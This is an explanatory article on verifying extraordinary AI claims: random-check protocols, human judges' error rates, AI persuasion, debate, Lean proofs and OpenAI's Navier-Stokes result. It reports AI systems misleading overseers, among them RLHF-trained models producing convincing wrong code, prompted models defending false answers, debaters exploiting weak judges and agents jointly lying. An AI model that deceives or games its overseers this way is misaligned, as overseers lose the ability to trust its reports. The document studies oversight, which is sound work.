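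Part of the problem is that a single failed check ends the review. The overseer could instead allow up to three reviews of nine checks each and accept the claim if it passes any one of the reviews. By the same bounds, she would still accept a false claim less than 1% of the time, and would accept a true one at least 92% of the time. She must set the number of reviews in advance, because repeating them until the claim passes would be another way of picking results.

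A 1% error level is also far too lax for an extraordinary claim. Passing the eight-check review guarantees a likelihood ratio of only about 100, which raises a probability of one in a million to about one in 10,000. With a threshold of a million, she would need 22 checks, and a true claim's guaranteed chance of passing would be only 26%.

### Small checks, large checks and follow-up questions

The overseer could also recalculate the whole matrix product. If she did this correctly, she would find any error, so q would be zero, but her risk of accepting a false claim would equal her chance of making a mistake in the recalculation. With many small checks, she accepts a false claim only if it passes all of them.

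Zhang and colleagues compare full multiplication with Freivalds checks for 20-by-20 matrices. They want to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. They assume that a person would make a mistake in the full multiplication 6.2% of the time, which is too often to meet the first target. Five Freivalds checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to 3.3%, and a true claim still passes at least 91% of the time.

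This works only if the small checks are much easier than the full multiplication. Each check needs a reliability of about 98.9%, compared with 95% for the full multiplication, because a true claim must pass all five. The person also has less time for each check. The result depends on numbers that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration. If the mental effort they assume for the full multiplication is halved, the full multiplication meets both targets too.

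A human reviewer will naturally want to follow up on anything suspicious, but nobody can say in advance how likely such questions are to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix them with random checks. In each round the overseer uses a random check with probability λ, and otherwise asks whatever she likes. If a random check exposes a false claim with a probability of at least ρ, then

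q = 1 − λρ

even if her own questions never expose anything. The AI must not know which kind of question it is answering.

This freedom makes the review longer. If she asks her own questions half the time, the matrix review takes 17 checks instead of 8. If only one round in five is a random check, the review of 100 requirements takes 1,663 rounds instead of 332. It is simpler for her to treat follow-up questions as clarification that doesn't count as evidence, and to use what she learns to spot errors or understand the next random check.

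### One lasting misunderstanding

Under the guarantee, c must be a valid bound after every possible dialogue, which is a much stronger requirement than being right 95% of the time on average.

Suppose the overseer has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the procedure from the start, so that she passes every check, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Over many reviews she would carry out 95% of checks correctly, just as in the example above. But a false matrix claim would now pass eight checks with a probability of

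0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^8 = 0.054

instead of less than 0.006. More checks would hardly help, because the misunderstanding would affect them all. Her 5% chance of misunderstanding acts like the chance of error or deception in a demonstration, and limits the likelihood ratio to 20.

The mistake is using the average for every round. After a false claim has passed seven checks, there is an 87% chance that the overseer has misunderstood the procedure, so her chance of doing the eighth check correctly is only 13%.

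An AI could cause such a misunderstanding by explaining the procedure wrongly at the start. It could also give accurate answers in a form that makes the comparison hard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that c must cover these cases, that an average success rate can't establish c, and that nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough. An overseer could reduce the danger by leaving the comparison to simple software or by giving different rounds to people who haven't discussed the task. She could also catch anyone who passes everything by including some results she knows are wrong.

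### Language models as provers and verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which language models play both parts. Most of the results come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026), whose method is called prover-verifier deliberation. One model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest of those claims, usually for up to 12 rounds. Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it.

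They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many subjects. The next table shows how often the second model accepted an unchanged answer. The last column is its acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong answers, which is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance.

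| Prover and verifier | Test | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.8 |
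| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 2.0 |

Even the best of these ratios is less than 4 bits, and it is based on only two wrong acceptances. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Computing this reversal requires knowing which answers were correct, as the later paper acknowledges, although Sedoc and colleagues present it as a warning sign that needs no answer key.

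The two papers give different figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond. In the May study's main experiment, the accepted answers covered 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were correct. In the later table, they covered 55% of the questions, and 93.5% were correct. The figures for the other two pairs match, so the Sonnet and Haiku results may come from different runs.

A much simpler method did at least as well in the May study: asking Sonnet each question eight times and marking the answer as reliable if it was the same every time. This happened for 72% of the questions, and Sonnet was right on 91.5% of them. Deliberation used about three model calls per question instead of eight, and it caught some errors that repeated sampling missed. When both methods marked an answer as reliable, it was correct 96.3% of the time.

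Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the correct answers and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's sincere mistakes, a higher rate than in either of these tests, presumably because Sonnet made those mistakes on harder questions.

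None of this tests the protocol's guarantee. The verifier chose its own questions, had no check with a known false-pass rate, and could accept an answer without asking anything. It also faced only two ways of lying, but the guaranteed bound has to hold for all of them.

### Proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean come close to an ideal check. If the proof checker works properly and nobody has added a false assumption, q is practically zero and c is practically one, so a single check is enough. The overseer doesn't need to understand the proof or trust its author.

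The overseer still needs to know that the formal statement says what the AI claimed. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. (For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded.) A faithful version says that if the set isn't empty, it has a point x at which the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the translator forgets to exclude the empty set, the statement is false. If the translator reverses the order, so that for every y there is an x at which the function is at least as large, the statement is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this statement, but that wouldn't prove the original theorem.

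AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean can make such mistakes without intending to deceive, because they keep revising until Lean accepts the result. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for its AI translator not to weaken a conclusion, add an assumption, or choose definitions that make the claim empty, and to leave a faithful statement unproved if it can't find a proof.

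*LeanSide* (2026) measured the problem in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, or 2%, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, or 19%. In 12 of these cases, the translator had corrected a student's small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because Lean would not otherwise accept the statement. If Lean could prove every misrepresented step, a proof would raise the odds that the student's step was correct by a factor of only about five.

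Even when a Lean theorem states a claim faithfully, its proof may not confirm the written argument that came with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. This proof shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't support the argument Astra was supposed to translate. Bastounis and colleagues raise the same objection to OpenAI's formalisation of its Navier-Stokes proof.

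The written problem may differ from what its author meant. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on the list of Erdős problems. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement before people got excited. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key condition in that version of the problem, which made it follow from a known result. The proof was valid, but it solved an easier problem than the one Erdős presumably had in mind.

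An overseer can greatly reduce these risks by controlling the statement herself. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI took most of its Lean statements from a public library and used an AI pipeline to write statements for the 17 problems the library lacked. Bloom reviewed every AI-written statement, and a separate program compares each submitted proof with the trusted statement. Reading one statement is usually far easier than reading a long proof, although a reader can still miss an omission like the empty set. If a false claim has a 2% chance of having a wrong but provable formal statement, a proof that Lean accepts can multiply the odds that the original claim is true by at most 50.

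### Claims that offer no such checks

Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to claims that are definitely true or false and whose evidence the human can reach. This excludes matters of taste and contested judgements. It can also exclude claims about what a program will do with every input, because a random test may have almost no chance of finding a rare failure. A formal proof can sometimes cover every input if the program has a precise specification.

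An overseer can choose the days on which to test an AI's claim that it predicts a yes-or-no event correctly nine times in ten, but the protocol suits this claim badly. If guessing works half the time, the running product reaches a million only after 20 correct predictions in a row, and a forecaster that really is right nine times in ten would manage that only 12% of the time. The overseer should instead count each miss as evidence against the claim and continue the test.

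Claims about an AI system's aims are even harder to check. An organiser can list everything that would make a schedule unworkable, but nobody can draw up a set of situations and know what share of them a badly motivated system would have to fail. If such a system can behave well in every situation the overseer can create, q is 1, and a pass leaves the running product unchanged.

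## How well people judge what an AI shows them

Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out the checks in Zhang and colleagues' protocol. Researchers have measured something similar: how often people accept an AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Those two rates let us treat an overseer like any other measuring instrument.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Her acceptance of a claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, or 1.2 bits of evidence for the claim. Her rejection has a ratio of 0.1/0.6, or 2.6 bits against it. These figures hold whatever the demonstration contained. A record of 45 correct forecasts in 50 gives 26.6 bits to someone who counts the hits, but only 1.2 bits to someone who learns just that this judge accepted the claim. Raising a one-in-a-million claim above even odds would require acceptances from 18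 such judges whose errors are independent.

False acceptances are the main limit on how much evidence the overseer's judgment provides. If she accepted every true claim, the ratio of her acceptance rate for true claims to her rate for false ones would rise only to 2.5, but if she accepted 4% of false claims instead of 40%, it would rise to 22.5. Both rates also depend on what she is judging. Someone counting hits will accept far fewer false claims than someone deciding whether an argument about chemistry sounds right.

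### Explanations that persuade

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but could seldom check the answer. They showed high-school graduates eight problems from a hard engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants were paid a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of support for the answers. The acceptance rates for wrong answers given below are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

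| What people saw with the question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 61% | 53% | 1.14 | 0.2 bits |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.24 | 0.3 bits |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.28 | 0.4 bits |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 1.38 | 0.5 bits |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.44 | 0.5 bits |

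An argument for the answer made people accept more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing arguments both for and against the answer helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who read the full reasoning gave the right verdict just as often, 60.4% of the time, although they accepted more answers of both kinds. Each group judged only about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, so many of the gaps between rows could be due to chance.

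Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern in fact-checking. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false, which other people had written to fool readers. Without help, people were right 59% of the time. An explanation from ChatGPT raised this to 74%, and ten passages from Wikipedia raised it to 73%, although people took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. But when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help.

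These readers agreed with ChatGPT 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. People who read only the passages, without seeing ChatGPT's verdict, reached the same verdict 79% of the time when ChatGPT was right and 46% when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.7. Each group had only 16 people, but the comparison suggests that an overseer should read the sources and form her own judgment before she reads the AI's explanation.

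ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023, which makes wrong explanations rarer but not necessarily easier to spot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 308 people, in which explanations again made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

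### Training that hides the mistakes

A contradiction is a useful warning only if systems don't learn to stay consistent when they are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches them to do this. In RLHF, developers reward a model for answers that people would rate highly, usually by training another model to imitate the ratings.

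Wen and colleagues asked 35 people to read an AI's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long text, then choose between the answers. They had three minutes per question. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program written by an AI was correct, and could run their own tests. Training the AI made people approve of its outputs more often, but hardly made the outputs more correct.

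| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Highest possible likelihood ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

The last column assumes that people accepted every correct output, so the real ratios were lower.

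After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the students wrote. Training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, and the students tended to write simple tests. An overseer who chooses her own checks learns less from them if the system has learned what people usually check.

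Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training code had cut the texts so short that roughly 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they corrected these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the sign of misleading behaviour they were looking for. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people.

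Despite their criticism, the acceptance rates are still valid measurements of what people believe when they are short of time. But the criticism greatly weakens the evidence that normal training produces such misleading answers. Wen and colleagues themselves found that a model rewarded for being correct misled people far less often. Both results fit the idea that a system learns to convince people when it has no good way to learn to be right.

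### Does it help to know how accurate the AI is?

A careful overseer could allow for an AI's errors if she knew how often it made them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested whether people do this. They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

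About half of the participants were told that the AI was right 76% of the time. In every round they also saw how often it was right about people over 21 and about people under 21. They revised their beliefs in much the same way as the other participants and were no more accurate at the end. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, they said 68% on average, while those who weren't given this information said 67%.

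The AI said "over" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were under, so this verdict had a likelihood ratio of 2.75. By the same reasoning, "under" favoured the younger age by a factor of 4. The next table compares people's average revisions with Bayes' rule. (The two middle rows use the midpoint of a ten-point range of beliefs.)

| Belief that the person is over 21 | The AI's verdict | Average belief afterwards | Belief by Bayes' rule |
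|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% |
| 45% | Over | 53% | 69% |
| 55% | Under | 47% | 23% |
| 98% | Under | 78% | 91% |

People who were undecided moved too little, and people who were nearly certain moved too far. The rise from 2.5% to 32% would have been right for a likelihood ratio of 18. The last column assumes that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to what people saw in the photograph. Because the AI and the people judged the same photograph, the AI's verdict may have been weaker evidence than the column shows, which would make the overreaction worse. The averages also obscure how often people left their answer unchanged, which was 79% of the time.

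This pattern is worrying for extraordinary claims, because the overseer is nearly certain that they are false. But someone who glances at a face for four seconds and says "2.5%" may only mean that the person looks young. A prior of one in a million that somebody has worked out and written down might be harder to shift. Overall, the participants would have done better to trust the AI more. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 66% after they heard its advice, but the AI alone was still more accurate than 91% of them.

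### A more persuasive speaker than any human

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let AI systems hold a conversation, whereas the AI in the previous experiment could only announce a verdict. People in the UK rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

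Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the AI had to write messages of the same length and at the same speed as theirs. In a separate experiment, people gave away an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI and an extra 7 pence after talking to a professional fundraiser.

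The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of facts it can assert. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when it had to write like a human. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that claims persuade people whether or not they are true. The difference between those percentages is weak evidence, because it is based on only 13 averages.

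Political proposals have no agreed correct answers, so this experiment can't measure how often judges are wrong. It does show why a change of mind may be poor evidence. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If the same system could also win over 48% of the opponents of the opposite proposal, its success in convincing someone would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The p/t limit on persuasion doesn't protect listeners here, because it assumes they understand how the speaker chooses what to show.

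An overseer could limit the length of an AI's messages, although this would also limit what she can learn from an honest AI. She could also wait before judging the claim. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### What a second AI adds

Another remedy is to have a second AI argue the other side. Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed this in 2018, calling it "debate", with a human or a weaker AI as the judge. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser. The experimenters tell the adviser which answer to defend, and that answer is right half the time (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

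A consultant can leave out evidence that hurts its case. In experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, many judges went wrong because a human consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same material can point out what is missing. Persuasive skill therefore lowers judges' accuracy in consultancy, where they agree with a stronger consultant more often whether or not it is right, but can raise it in debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that training debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate.

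Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review these experiments and note that the good results came when debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, as in Michael's and Khan's experiments. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage in 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

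Two newer experiments tested human judges without a hidden text that only the debaters could see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as "mirror life", and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides, with three short turns for each. If true and false answers are equally common and judges err equally often on both, a verdict from a judge with accuracy A has a likelihood ratio of A/(1 − A).

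| Experiment | Set-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Likelihood ratio of the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 2.3 |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 1.5 |
| Little-known subjects | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| Little-known subjects | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 0.95 |

In both experiments, debate helped and consultancy did not. Consultancy did the most harm to people who started with mainstream views on COVID-19 and met a consultant who disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

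The large gain on little-known subjects is less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues ensured that about half of their judges began with a false belief about the subject, and these judges started out below chance. If the debate had only confused everybody into guessing at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The final 57.6% means 53 right answers from 92 people, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The COVID-19 experiment is better evidence that debate helps people find the truth.

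Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among judges who had read a debate and rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, a likelihood ratio of 3. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not make them more accurate.

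Adding more judges can't easily make up for such weak verdicts. If each judge's vote has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, a claim that starts at one-in-a-million odds needs about 41 more votes for it than against it to reach even odds. This assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, but judges who read the same debate could all fall for the same trick.

AI judges did not reliably benefit from reading debates. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that when Joshua Engels and colleagues compared several methods of oversight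 in games in 2025, debate worked best for a given gap in skill, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Debate before a judge who ignores selection

Debate should favour the truth if true answers are easier to support than false ones. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses the case where AI agents know the answer and plan perfectly, but the human has selection neglect, treating every piece of evidence as if nobody had picked it.

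The main result concerns a question with two possible answers. The agents choose their answers in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. If they disagree, each agent presents one piece of evidence per round. Each piece multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by e (about 2.7) if that answer is false and by e^(1 + λ) if it is true, so λ measures how much easier the truth is to support. The human then picks the more probable answer, and a randomly chosen agent that proposed it wins. Each agent's utility depends mainly on winning and very slightly on whether the human is right.

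Suppose that λ is small but positive, and that the agents would slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Two agents will nevertheless both tell the truth:

1. If they disagree, they present equal amounts of evidence, and the true answer gains a little in each round. With enough rounds, it wins.
2. The second agent should therefore give the true answer whatever the first one said. If the first agent lied, the second wins alone. If the first told the truth, a lie would lose.
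3. The first agent can foresee this, so it tells the truth as well.

With three agents, all of them lie. Two agents on the same side present twice as much evidence as one opponent, which outweighs a small λ. If the first two agents disagree, the third decides the outcome and is equally likely to win whichever side it joins, so its slight preference for a wrong answer makes it join the liar. The second agent foresees this and lies, and so does the first. The human hears the same false answer three times, with no debate.

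Sornwanee proves that the same holds for any even or odd number of agents if λ and the agents' interest in the human's answer are small enough. If false answers are easier to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses, so that an odd number of agents tells the truth and an even number lies.

The same reasoning extends to a case the theorems don't cover, in which true and false answers are equally easy to support. Two opposed agents would then cancel each other out, and the human would keep her original belief. Both agents would therefore tell her whatever she already thought more likely, and she would reject every extraordinary claim, including the true ones. With three agents, the outcome would depend entirely on whether their goal was for her to be right.

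Even when the truth has an advantage, it takes a long debate to convince a human of a claim they find very unlikely. If the human initially gives a true claim a one-in-a-million chance and λ is 0.1, two opposed agents must debate for 139 rounds before the human considers the claim more likely true than false.

Real systems are unlikely to plan this precisely, and an overseer would seldom know the sign of λ or what the agents want, so these theorems are a poor basis for choosing the number of debaters. They are more useful as a warning that unanimous advisers may all be wrong and that competition alone doesn't make honesty the best strategy.

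### Flaws that nobody can find

The main objection to debate is that a false claim may be easier to defend than to refute. Suppose an AI supports a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opposing AI can identify the claim as false but not which step is wrong. If it picks a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. It can say that the argument contains a mistake, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. If honest and dishonest opponents would say this equally often, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the judge no evidence about whether the argument is sound. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

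When a consultant hides evidence, an opposing debater can quote the missing passage, but it can't point out an error that it hasn't found. Consistent with this distinction, Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Distrusting long arguments would protect the judge from the false argument, but it would also lead her to reject a sound one of the same length. If she thinks each of the 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, then the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

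Another way to reduce the problem is to change the rules, as Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025. In their protocol, the AI systems act as "prover" and "estimator" and break the argument into smaller parts. Chen and colleagues' random checks also work without anyone knowing where the errors are, but 90 checks would usually miss a single fatal flaw in a 1,000-step argument. The surest remedy for that kind of argument is to check every step by machine, which is possible only when someone can state the claim and its proof formally.

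## What the evidence for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof supports

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a machine could check in this way, and presented it as the answer to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion, and f is any outside force. Nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered a million dollars each for solutions to this and six other "Millennium" problems.

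Anyone who takes OpenAI's announcement at face value accepts four claims: that a formal statement is true, that it expresses the problem mathematicians meant, that the system found the proof without help from other people's unpublished work, and that the system can do such work in general. The evidence varies greatly from claim to claim.

### From a rumour to a proof

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his own time, had spent about a year on related problems. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, on August 15 they found a blowup for the Euler equations (the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity) with a smooth external force. They verified the proof in Lean a week later.

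OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few easier ones, all using a new, unreleased model. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, where the successful group had about 10,000 running at once. That group had a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

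Buckmaster had meanwhile written to a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the rumours were probably about him and Alpöge. They spoke on September 6, and Buckmaster says that OpenAI offered him two ways of sharing the credit, both excluding Alpöge. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The day after they spoke, Buckmaster released rough drafts of three papers and a statement questioning how OpenAI's work had begun.

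OpenAI described its result to reporters on September 8. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that anyone could already check Buckmaster and Alpöge's Lean files, while OpenAI had shown nothing. OpenAI then released a 166-page manuscript and its own Lean code.

| Claim | What outsiders had at the press call | What publication added |
|---|---|---|
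| The formal statement is true | OpenAI's word | A file that anyone can check |
| It is the problem mathematicians meant | OpenAI's description | The exact statement, to compare with Clay's text |
| The system had no help from unpublished work | OpenAI's denial | A more qualified denial, and a proof to compare with the rivals' work |
| The system can do such work in general | One reported success | One checkable success, with figures for the effort |

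The press call was already some evidence. A company that announces a machine-checked proof can expect mathematicians to ask for the file, so it takes a large risk if it has no valid proof. But if a reader thought there was a one in 50 chance that OpenAI would make such an announcement without a valid proof, because it was mistaken or exaggerating, the call could multiply her odds that the proof was valid by at most 50. After publication, she no longer had to rely on OpenAI for the first claim, because other people could run the code.

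### Is the formal statement true?

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that the Lean code compiles and that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof is correct. Very little of that consensus comes from anyone having followed the argument. Gómez-Serrano said the manuscript "is not written for humans", and James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from it.

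The best alternative explanation is a technical fault. The code could contain an extra assumption or a gap marked for Lean to ignore, or Lean itself could have a bug. Software can search for added assumptions and gaps, and people can guard against a bug by running the proof through checkers written by different programmers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's November proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about the limits of efficient computation, passed three such checkers. All of them would still accept a proof of the wrong statement, so somebody also has to read the statement.

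Also in November, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with help from Claude, and he released 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the next day, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its main library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Neither organisation appears to have certified OpenAI's Navier-Stokes files.

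Bastounis and colleagues compared the manuscript with the Lean code and found that some of the intermediate results differ. For example, one lemma in the manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

The manuscript's argument leaves a sum over two-dimensional frequencies whose terms shrink like 1/r³ at distance r from zero. There are roughly r terms at each distance, so the sum behaves like a sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses the extra derivative to make the terms shrink like 1/r⁴. Both sums are finite, so the mismatch is no reason to think the lemma is false. But the Lean theorem is weaker than the lemma, so it doesn't confirm it.

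In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound from the manuscript's by a different argument, and neither bound clearly implies the other. Bastounis and colleagues also told Astra they were worried about the first lemma, and it identified the mismatch there in under four minutes. An AI's agreement with a worried user is normally weak evidence, but Astra cited the lines of code, which anyone can compare with the manuscript.

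OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This is quite plausible, but by saying so OpenAI concedes the main point, because Lean would then have checked only one of the proofs, and mathematicians would have to referee the other in the usual way. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the manuscript is wrong.

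### Is it the problem mathematicians meant?

Charles Fefferman's official problem statement for the Clay prize lists four ways to win it. Options A and B require a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth, either in infinite space or in space that repeats periodically. Options C and D require a flow that breaks down in one of those settings. Only C and D allow an outside force, and OpenAI's theorem proves both C and D.

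Allowing a force means one can choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation, and solve for the force f that would produce it. Usually f becomes infinite too, so the result is trivial. The hard part is finding a flow for which f stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into an ever thinner thread. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit, but they cancel except for a smooth remainder, which is f. Without a force, they would have to cancel completely.

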